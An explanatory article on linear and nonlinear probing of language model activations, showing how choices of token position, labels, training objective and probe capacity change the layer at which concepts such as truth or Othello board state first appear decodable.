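# How probe design changes which layer of a language model seems to encode a concept first

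## What a layer-by-layer probe measures

Probing is a method for finding out what a neural network represents internally. A researcher runs a trained model on labeled examples, records its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict the labels from them. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information correlated with the label. Language models compute in a series of steps called layers, so researchers often train a probe on each layer and report where a concept such as truth or sentiment first "appears". They use the results to explain how models work and to decide which layer of a running model to monitor for something like deception.

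The layer where a concept first seems to be encoded depends partly on the model and partly on the probe's design. Distinguishing the two effects requires some background on what happens inside the model.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer breaks into "un", "h" and "appiness". An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. These vectors, called embeddings, are layer 0.

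Another 32 layers follow, each a transformer block with two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. For example, it can move information from "baseball" to a later "bat", so that the vector for "bat" loses its animal features. The other part, a small feed-forward network or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately.

Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old content in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update as follows, leaving out normalization:

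h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ. Each vector after layer 12 is the sum of an embedding and the outputs of the first twelve attention sublayers and twelve MLPs. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vectors have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so one probe design fits them all. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns each vector into a score for every possible next token.

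### Running a layer sweep

The practice of fitting a linear classifier at each layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio worked on image networks and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same system. Each probe multiplies the activations by a learned weight matrix, adds an offset and converts the result into probabilities. They blocked the probe's training signal from reaching the network, so training the probe left the network unchanged.

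In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran a typical modern layer-by-layer probe. They fed 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half true and half false, to the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. At every layer they saved the vector at the final token, which is always the period. They kept the model's weights frozen and trained a separate probe for each layer on 1,116 of the statements, then tested it on the remaining 478. Each probe subtracts the average vector, takes a weighted sum of the 4,096 coordinates and converts the sum into a probability that the statement is true.

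The score was AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Claims about which layer encodes a concept first are based on a plot of the held-out score against layer number. The score was almost perfect from layer 4 for statements about cities, but it rose at much later layers for arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 52".

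Many researchers don't probe every layer. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the usual shortcut of picking a middle layer, based on the rule of thumb that middle layers contain the most information. At the other extreme, some researchers train a probe for every combination of layer and token position.

### What "by layer N" can mean

Papers use these curves to make claims about what the model does. Keller and Eisenmann write that a model determines the truth of a statement "already in the early to middle processing steps". Their evidence is an experiment by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in which a linear classifier trained on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) goes further and assigns each concept a "belief point" at some depth in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. *Psychological Concept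 Neurons* (2026) uses more careful wording, describing its sweep as a search for where information "becomes easier to read out".

The sentence about truth can mean that the information is present, so that the vectors at layer 12 differ, possibly in a complex way, between true and false statements. It can also mean that a given probe, here a linear classifier with a particular training set and preprocessing, can extract the information. The word "determines" suggests that the model uses the information, so that later layers would compute something else without it.

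A probe measures whether information can be extracted from a layer's activations. If it predicts the label on fair test examples, those activations must contain something correlated with the label. But the model may not use that information, because activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers don't use, as Barez and colleagues point out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches between what probes can extract and what affects the output in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens showing the objects with those from another image changed the model's answer, although probes there recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these tokens, but the same replacement no longer changed the answer.

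The claim that a model first encodes a concept at layer N implies that no earlier layer encodes it. The only evidence for this is poor probe scores at those earlier layers. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low probe accuracy as an improper use of probing. The accuracy may be low because the probe was too weak or the training set too small.

### Why later layers hold nothing new

A layer of a transformer can't add information about the input that wasn't already present in the layer before it. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data-processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). In a transformer, the full set of vectors at layer 13 depends on the text only through the full set at layer 12. Layer 12 therefore holds at least as much information about the truth of the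 statement as layer 13, and the plain embeddings at layer 0 hold at least as much as either.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned the inequality into an equality. They assume that no two sentences ever produce exactly the same vectors. The assumption is mild, because there are only countably many sentences and the space of vectors is continuous. It follows that one could in principle run the model backwards and recover the sentence. Write T for the label, S for the sentence, and BERT(S) for all the vectors that BERT, an early transformer from Google, computes from it. Then

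I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms of the inequality are the same quantity, so the middle term must equal them. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

The mutual information between a sentence's tokens and its truth value does not depend on how much work it takes to get from one to the other. It measures what an observer with unlimited knowledge and computation could learn from the tokens, and such an observer might have a list of every possible sentence with its correct label. That observer could tell from the tokens alone whether "The city of Paris is in France" is true, although a language model has to retrieve the fact from its weights.

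Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and found that the probe error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block they probed, although no layer can contain more information about the picture than the pixels do. To show that information can be present but hard to use, they put a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains more information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph. So when a paper reports that a model first encodes a concept at layer N, it usually means that the concept first becomes easy to extract there.

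The argument applies to all token positions taken together. At a single position, which is all most sweeps look at, information can grow because attention brings it in from other positions. In the sweep by Poulis and colleagues, the final token is a period in every statement, so its layer-0 vector is always the same and no probe could beat chance on it. In models like Llama, attention runs only backwards, so the vector at a position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). A probe on "Paris" therefore cannot detect, at any depth, which country the sentence is about to name.

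It is less clear how long the growth at one position lasts. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token in such models, and they found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. In exact arithmetic, the last vector therefore identifies the whole prompt. The proof needs only one attention head to separate two prompts, so the same reasoning should hold from layer 1 onward. But real hardware rounds numbers, and Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that quantization, which stores numbers more coarsely, can create collisions. If a trace of the country's name is smaller than the rounding error, no probe at that position can detect it until attention brings in a stronger copy. Some of the early rise in a single-position curve may therefore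 come from information arriving at that position rather than changing form, and a layer sweep alone cannot distinguish the two.

### Usable information

If presence is nearly trivial, the interesting quantity is ease of extraction. Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of it and knew of only one possible attempt, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The idea is to replace the unlimited observer with a limited one. Pick a family V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach when it predicts the label Y from the activations X, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Let H_V(Y | ∅) be the lowest loss without seeing the activations. The usable information, or V-information,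 is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

With equal numbers of true and false statements, a predictor with no input can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit per statement. Suppose the best linear probe at some layer gives the correct label a probability of 90% every time. Its loss is about 0.15 bits per statement, so that layer holds about 0.85 bits of linearly usable information about the label. If V, the set of allowed probes, contains every possible function, the formula equals ordinary mutual information.

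Ordinary mutual information between a layer and a concept cannot rise with depth, because an observer with unlimited computing power could compute layer 13 from layer 12. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of a layer's activations. If layer 13 puts the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up, the usable information rises even though no new information has been added. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but a reader without the computing power to break the code can use only the plain text.

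For example, suppose a layer stores two facts along separate directions: whether the named city lies in the named country, and whether the sentence contains "not". A statement is true when exactly one of the two holds. If all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum does better than guessing, so the linearly usable information about truth is zero, even though the two facts together determine whether the statement is true. If the next layer combines the two facts and stores the result along a separate direction, that information can rise to one bit.

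Something similar seems to happen in Llama. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative city statements. From layer 4 the probes were nearly perfect on such statements, but at layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. A probe that tracks only whether the city and country match would do the same. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled both kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along a direction that flips with negation and how much lies along one that does not. At layer 7, the direction that flips had a share of about 0.38, and the other had about 0.1. At layer 12 each had about 0.33, and in deeper layers the direction that does not flip had the larger share. The 94% figure also comes from layer 12, in a close relative of the same model. Truth can therefore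 defensibly be said to appear at layer 4 or near the middle, depending on which sentences the probe has to handle.

A rise in usable information need not reflect anything the model has learned. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small digit-recognition network before any training, and its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

### The choices in a sweep

Anyone who wants to name a layer has to settle a number of things first, in roughly this order:

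- which examples to label, and what counts as a positive one;
- what objective to train the probe on;
- which token position to read, or whether to combine several;
- how much capacity to give the probe, where some researchers want the simplest one that works and others the strongest available;
- what baseline it has to beat, since in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a study of six levels of thinking skill, telltale words put even the earliest layers well above the chance rate of 16.7%;
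- what rule turns the curve into a single layer, such as the peak or the first crossing of a threshold;
- whether to train a probe at all, or to read the intermediate vectors through the model's own unembedding;
- whether to intervene on the activations, to see if the model uses what the probe found;
- for a safety monitor, which layer to attach it to.

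## Choosing labels, training objective and token position

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples at the token position it reads, even if that isn't the concept the researcher intended. The choice of token position, labels and training objective can therefore change the onset layer, the first layer at which a concept counts as readable.

### Which tokens to read

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3-8B to detect ambition in short passages. They compared probes that used the last token's vector with probes that used the average of all the tokens' vectors. At layer 0, the probes using the average reached 87% accuracy, while those using the last token were close to chance, which is 50%. The average remained more accurate at most later layers, though its lead shrank with depth.

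As with the periods in the city statements, the last token's layer-0 vector contains nothing about the words before it. Averaging brings those words in. If e₁ to e_N are the token vectors and w holds the probe's weights, the score for the average is

w · (e₁ + … + e_N)/N = (w · e₁ + … + w · e_N)/N

The probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. At layer 0 a token's vector depends only on which token it is, so the same token always gets the same score and word order makes no difference. One pair in the dataset contrasts "I aim to reach a million followers this year" with "I need the followers to see this". A probe that gives high scores to "aim", "reach" and "million" gets this pair right before the first transformer block has run.

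With a threshold of 85% accuracy, the onset of ambition is at layer 0 for the averaged vectors. The last-token probe scored 81% at layer 1 and 91% at layer 15, so its onset is somewhere between layers 2 and 15. Even the 81% may partly reflect word choice, because one round of attention can collect a weighted average of the earlier tokens at the last position.

Averaging works less well on longer texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated 50 stories of 32 sentences each, with ambition only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. At layer 13, the last-token probe's output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell afterwards. A probe on the running average did not show this pattern, because the other sentences diluted the signal from those two.

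Probing at the last token can also mislead. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied true and false statements in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. At the final word, the largest differences between vectors sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the period after it, where the smaller models seem to gather information about the whole statement. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, did this for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish translations. Even within one model, a sweep at the period could therefore give a fair onset for one dataset and a misleading one for another.

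When a model writes a long answer, the relevant position differs from one example to the next. In "The capital is Canberra, which lies inland", the answer's correctness depends on "Canberra", which comes several tokens before the end. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, search for these exact-answer tokens using simple rules and a second language model that extracts the short answer from the long one. They focus on four positions: the token before the exact answer, its first token, its last token and the token after it. Probing each layer at these positions produces four curves for the same concept, and their onsets can differ.

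### What the labels mark

Researchers often build training sets from contrast pairs, two texts that should differ only in the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues took template sentences from old books and had GPT-4o write one ambitious and one unambitious imitation of each. They kept a pair only if a separately prompted classifier gave its two texts opposite labels. The texts in a pair share a sentence structure but not a vocabulary, so the 87% at layer 0 measures how well the vocabulary predicts the label.

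True and false statements about cities can be matched more closely. Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement for each city. They drew the false countries at the same rates as the true ones, so statements ending in "China" were no more likely to be true than others. Truth then depends on the combination of city and country, which a word list cannot capture. A linear probe on averaged layer-0 vectors should do no better than chance on this set.

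Even when words are balanced across true and false statements, a probe could succeed by detecting likely text instead of truth. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at r = 0.85 for affirmative city statements and r = 0.95 for affirmative Spanish translations. Negation reversed the correlation, to −0.63 for city statements and −0.89 for translations, because "France" is still the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely nonfactual text. These probes were accurate on the affirmative translations but worse than chance on some datasets where probable statements tend to be false.

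In all these sets, researchers wrote the text and labeled it using facts about the world. If a model has learned something false and represents a true statement as false, the label won't match the model's representation, and the probe's score will drop for reasons unrelated to depth. Marks and Tegmark limited this problem by using only simple, uncontroversial statements. Other researchers let the model answer questions and label each answer as correct or incorrect. A probe trained on these labels learns to detect signs that the model has made a mistake, which may appear at a different depth from the truth of a sentence someone else wrote.

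Labels from the model's own answers have shortcuts too, since wrong answers may be longer or phrased differently. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed these by appending the word "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to predict whether the appended word was right. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The new label z is

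z = c after "True", and z = 1 − c after "False"

Each answer type appears equally often with each appended word, so neither the answer's length or style nor the word alone predicts z better than chance. A probe can do better only by combining the answer type and the word.

Bhandari and colleagues compared this scheme with ordinary correct/incorrect labels in three small models, using trivia questions and nonlinear probes. With the new labels, the best layer was 14 instead of 13 in Gemma-2-2B, 14 instead of 12 in Llama-3.2-3B, and 20 instead of 10 in Qwen2.5-3B. The labels alone may not explain these differences, because the probes with ordinary labels read the end of the answer while the others read the appended word. Layer 10 was also the shallowest layer tested. On new questions from the training dataset, the ordinary labels gave higher scores in two of the three models. On two other datasets,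 the new labels gave higher scores in five of six comparisons, which suggests that the probes with ordinary labels had relied partly on quirks of the training questions.

### How deep truth probes sit

Researchers have placed truth probes at quite different depths. Marks and Tegmark placed theirs at layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. Both layers are about 38% of the way through their models. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of users affect a model's trust and cooperation, applies Bürger and colleagues' method at layer 49 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, or 77% of the way through. That probe separated true from false statements perfectly, with or without negation.

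A probe works well at these layers, but truth may be readable much earlier. Marks and Tegmark chose theirs by copying activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and checking which copies changed the model's answer. Bürger and colleagues chose the layer with the largest gap between the average activations for true and false statements, relative to the spread within each group. When Poulis and colleagues computed this ratio for nine kinds of statement in Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked at different layers for different kinds.

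The training statements matter because truth and negation interact. Bürger and colleagues describe the activation vector a of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. Truth therefore lies along t_G + t_P in affirmative statements and along t_G − t_P in negated ones. A probe that has learned the affirmative direction separates negated statements with a strength proportional to

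(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

While t_P is longer than t_G, this number is negative and the probe ranks negated statements backwards. The probe performs at chance when the two vectors are equally long, and ranks negated statements correctly once t_G is longer.

This fits the reversed rankings that Poulis and colleagues found at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the roughly equal shares of the two directions at layer 12. It also fits Marks and Tegmark's plots of activations from LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, affirmative and negated city statements separated in opposite directions. These directions were later at right angles, and they lined up in still later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like a close association between "Paris" and "France", and that a more abstract notion of truth becomes prominent later.

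The onset comes at a deeper layer for more complicated statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, clear structure emerged in later layers for statements that join two facts with "and". Poulis and colleagues tested claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Probes reached an AUROC of about 1.0 by the early to middle layers when the list had two cities, but with five cities the AUROC rose in later layers and reached only about 0.75. Most of the drop occurred between two and three cities. Three is the shortest list for which the model has to count rather than check whether both cities match.

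### Supervised objectives

Linear probes trained on the same examples and token positions can still learn different directions. Let x be the activation vector, y the label (1 or 0), μ₁ and μ₀ the average activation vectors of the two classes, and C the covariance matrix, which measures how the coordinates vary together within a class.

Logistic regression chooses the weights w and offset b that minimize the total of

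−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], with p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Difference of means involves no optimization and uses the vector from one average to the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects that vector for the covariance:

w = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

For example, suppose that truth changes only the first coordinate of x, while sentence length changes the first and second coordinates equally. Difference of means uses only the first coordinate, so length also affects the score. LDA subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which removes the effect of length and keeps the effect of truth. Logistic regression makes a similar adjustment. Marks and Tegmark proved that, given unlimited data, it finds the same direction as LDA when both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

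Difference of means should therefore need a layer where truth accounts for more of the variation, while the other two can pick out a weaker signal. Bhandari and colleagues ran all three on the same balanced labels. The table gives the best layer for each, with its AUROC on validation questions in brackets.

| Model | Logistic regression | LDA | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 (0.73) | 14 (0.77) | 20 (0.66) |
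| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 (0.62) | 16 (0.66) | 26 (0.55) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11 (0.65) | 11 (0.70) | 11 (0.54) |

In Llama, which has 28 layers, the choice between LDA and difference of means moves the best layer by ten. These layers are where AUROC peaks, not where the concept first becomes decodable, and a peak AUROC of 0.55 is so close to chance that its position means little. If a concept counted as decodable at an AUROC of 0.6, LDA would show an onset in all three models, but difference of means would show none in Llama or Qwen, at least among the layers Bhandari and colleagues probed, which start at layer 10.

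Difference of means does better in other settings. It generalized about as well as logistic regression on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. Even in Qwen, where it was weakest on the training dataset, it had the highest score of any probe on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects. Part of that score may come from the labels, because the models often asked for clarification on PopQA and the automatic grading counted those replies as wrong.

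The objective also affects how well a probe trained on simple statements generalizes to lies. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger et al.) introduces a training method that separately estimates the general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P. The resulting classifier was 95% accurate on lies that models told in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

### Contrast-consistent search

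Training a supervised probe requires labels from someone who knows the right answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and so can be applied when nobody knows the answers. The later tuned lens also uses no human labels, but it is trained on the model's own final predictions.

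CCS starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). One of the two texts is true, but the method does not use the information about which. The two texts also end in different words, so a probe at the last token could tell them apart at layer 0. To remove this cue, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors and the average "No" vector from all the "No" vectors. It then trains a linear probe with output p, a probability of truth, to minimize the average over all questions of

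[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence. Without it, a probe that always outputs 0.5 would have zero loss. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The loss does not determine which side of 0.5 means "yes", so Burns and colleagues scored both options and kept the better one.

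Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts cut the accuracy of direct answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed above 82% when it used activations from the model's encoder, which processes the question, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it used activations from the decoder, which produces the answer.

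Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue that CCS does not specifically find knowledge. They prove that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe achieves a perfect loss. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero for every question, whether the property is that the right answer is yes or that the question is long. The proof shows only that such probes are possible. Which one training finds depends on the activations and the starting point.

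Farquhar and colleagues added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of movie review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Without the extra words, CCS distinguished positive from negative reviews well. With them, its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the 50 training runs produced a probe that identified the random word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the content of the review. Two standard clustering methods made the same mistakes. This suggests that unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent after the averages are subtracted. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference within the pairs, but that the next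 most salient one need not be knowledge.

An unsupervised sweep may therefore find the layer where truth becomes the most prominent difference, possibly well after the layer where a supervised probe can first detect it. In Chinchilla's activations, the random words formed the main clusters, but positive and negative reviews were still visibly separated within those clusters.

There is little evidence on how far the onset would move, because the main comparisons of supervised and unsupervised probes each use a single layer. Burns and colleagues read the last layer by default, although CCS worked better in the middle layers of UnifiedQA and of T5, a related Google model. Farquhar and colleagues read layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 and report that other layers often gave similar results. CCS trailed logistic regression by 12.5 points at the last layer. If CCS trails by that much at other layers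 too, it would reach any fixed accuracy threshold at a later layer or not at all.

### Testing whether the onset moves

A researcher can check how much an onset depends on the training set by holding out a topic, a wording or a format. They train a probe at every layer, then score each probe on ordinary test examples and on examples that differ only in the held-out topic, wording or format, keeping the model, token position and threshold the same. If both score curves cross the threshold at the same layer, the onset does not depend on that feature of the training set.

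Probes trained at a single layer can work well on a new topic. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". These probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. A change of wording can be more disruptive than a change of topic. For probes trained on affirmative city statements, adding "not" to the test statements moved the onset from the early to the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

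Prompt format also affects probe results, especially for harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Probes trained without the question still worked on simple city statements, apart from a few layers. On arithmetic, they lost much of their accuracy at the layers where the truth of bare equations first became readable. Retraining on the new format did not restore the original onset. For equations with one or two operations, accuracy no longer rose sharply at one layer but climbed gradually and peaked only in the final layers. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* that truth probes transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

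A layer can have a general representation of truth even if a probe trained on it fails to transfer. Earlier researchers had often taken failed transfer as evidence that no such representation existed, an inference that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) dispute in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. For example, when t_G and t_P have equal length, a probe trained on affirmative statements performs at chance on negated ones, even though t_G is present. The remedy is to train a new probe on both kinds of statement and test it on topics it has not seen. Bürger and colleagues trained their classifier on both kinds at layer 12, close to where t_G and t_P have equal length.

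## Choosing the probe's capacity

Most of the probes described so far are linear. A researcher can also use a probe with more capacity, meaning one that can fit more labelings of the same examples. Capacity depends on whether the probe is linear or an MLP, how large it is, how strongly training penalizes large weights, and how many training examples there are. Raising capacity often moves a concept's onset to an earlier layer, but a larger probe can also do worse than a linear one.

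### A concept made from two features

Suppose layer 1 of a model stores two features, a and b, along separate directions. Each is +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The concept is their product ab, which is +1 when the features match and −1 when they differ.

A linear probe computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts +1 when the score is positive. The scores of the two matching cases, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), average to c because the other terms cancel. The scores of the two non-matching cases also average to c. No linear probe can get all four cases right, because c would have to be both positive and negative. The best result is three out of four, for example with the score a + b − 1. Logistic regression does worse because it minimizes the log loss rather than the number of errors. Its loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, which gives every case a probability of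 0.5.

An MLP probe needs only two hidden units to get all four cases right. Each unit applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

| a | b | Concept ab | Linear score: a + b − 1 | MLP score: ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | +1 |

Suppose that layer 2 computes ab and writes it to a third coordinate. A linear probe can read that coordinate and ignore the others, so it is always right. In the same model, the onset is layer 2 with a linear probe but layer 1 with an MLP probe, because the MLP probe multiplies the features itself. The feed-forward part of a transformer block is also an MLP, so a large enough probe can compute some of what the next layer would compute.

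The result also depends on the examples. If b is +1 in 90% of them, a linear probe that reads only a is right 90% of the time at layer 1. With an accuracy threshold of 85%, the probe's onset moves from layer 2 to layer 1. A dataset of only affirmative statements is the extreme case, because the feature for negation never varies.

In the early layers of Llama, truth may be encoded as the product of two other features. In the formula from Bürger and colleagues, the direction t_P carries τp, the product of the truth value τ and the polarity p. Since p is +1 or −1, multiplying τp by p gives τ. An MLP probe trained on affirmative and negated statements could therefore read truth from layers where t_P dominates, provided that those layers also encode polarity. A linear probe at the same layers would have to rely on the weaker direction t_G.

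### Othello-GPT

The product problem occurs in a small model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from random legal games. The model never saw a board or the rules, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

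Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer. MLP probes had an error rate of 11.3% at layer 1 and 1.7% at layer 7. The linear probes did best at layer 3 and the MLPs at layer 7, but the linear probes' error rates were so similar across layers that their best layer means little. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board seemed to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

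In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but instead labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives their probes' accuracy in percent, using their layer numbering.

| Layer | Linear probe, black/white | MLP probe, black/white | Linear probe, mine/yours |
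|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The mine/yours column probably starts one layer later than its label. The embedding contains only the latest move, which is not enough to predict 90.9% of the board correctly, and the other two probes score just over 60% there. With a threshold of 95%, the MLP's onset is layer 3. The mine/yours onset is layer 2 as printed, or layer 3 if the column is one layer off. The linear probe for black and white never reaches 95%.

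The two sets of labels differ by a product. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc's color, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

color = m × t

Othello-GPT represents m, whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, along a direction. To find the piece's color, a probe has to multiply m by t, which encodes whose turn it is. An MLP can do this but a linear probe can't. The linear probe's 75% accuracy fits this explanation. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of the rest would be right about 76% of the time (53% + 47%/2).

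A poor linear score can therefore mean that the researcher chose labels that don't match the model's own variables. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that with the mine/yours labels, a linear probe works even on a one-layer version of the model. The MLP result was also correct, since the activations do determine the color of each disc. But the model doesn't encode color along a separate direction at the layer where an MLP can decode it, and it might not do so at any layer.

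### Word identity and word form in 25 models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared linear and MLP probes in 25 language models. The probes predicted either a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") or its inflection (such as past tense or plural). The linear probe was a regression with a small penalty on large weights, and the MLP had one hidden layer of 64 units. Both used the model's representation of the word's last token.

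The table shows their accuracy on English text in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a 24-layer model from Microsoft.

| Property and probe | Layer 0 | 25% depth | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma, linear | 0.914 | 0.805 | 0.673 | 0.482 | 0.309 |
| Lemma, MLP | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.781 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Inflection, linear | 0.939 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.960 | 0.955 |
| Inflection, MLP | 0.944 | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.957 |

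For inflection, the choice of probe hardly matters. The two accuracies differ by about one percentage point at most.

The lemma is easiest to read at layer 0, so the probe's capacity affects the layer where the lemma stops being decodable. The linear probe falls below the 70% threshold between layers 6 and 12, and the MLP does so between layers 12 and 18. The MLP's advantage nearly disappears by the last layer. Neither probe can extract the lemma well there, though the model may still encode it.

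The gap is larger in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Halfway through the model, the linear probe identified 61% of lemmas and the MLP identified 90%. Among the depths in Li and Subramani's tables, the linear probe was most accurate at layer 0, while the MLP was most accurate a quarter of the way through the model.

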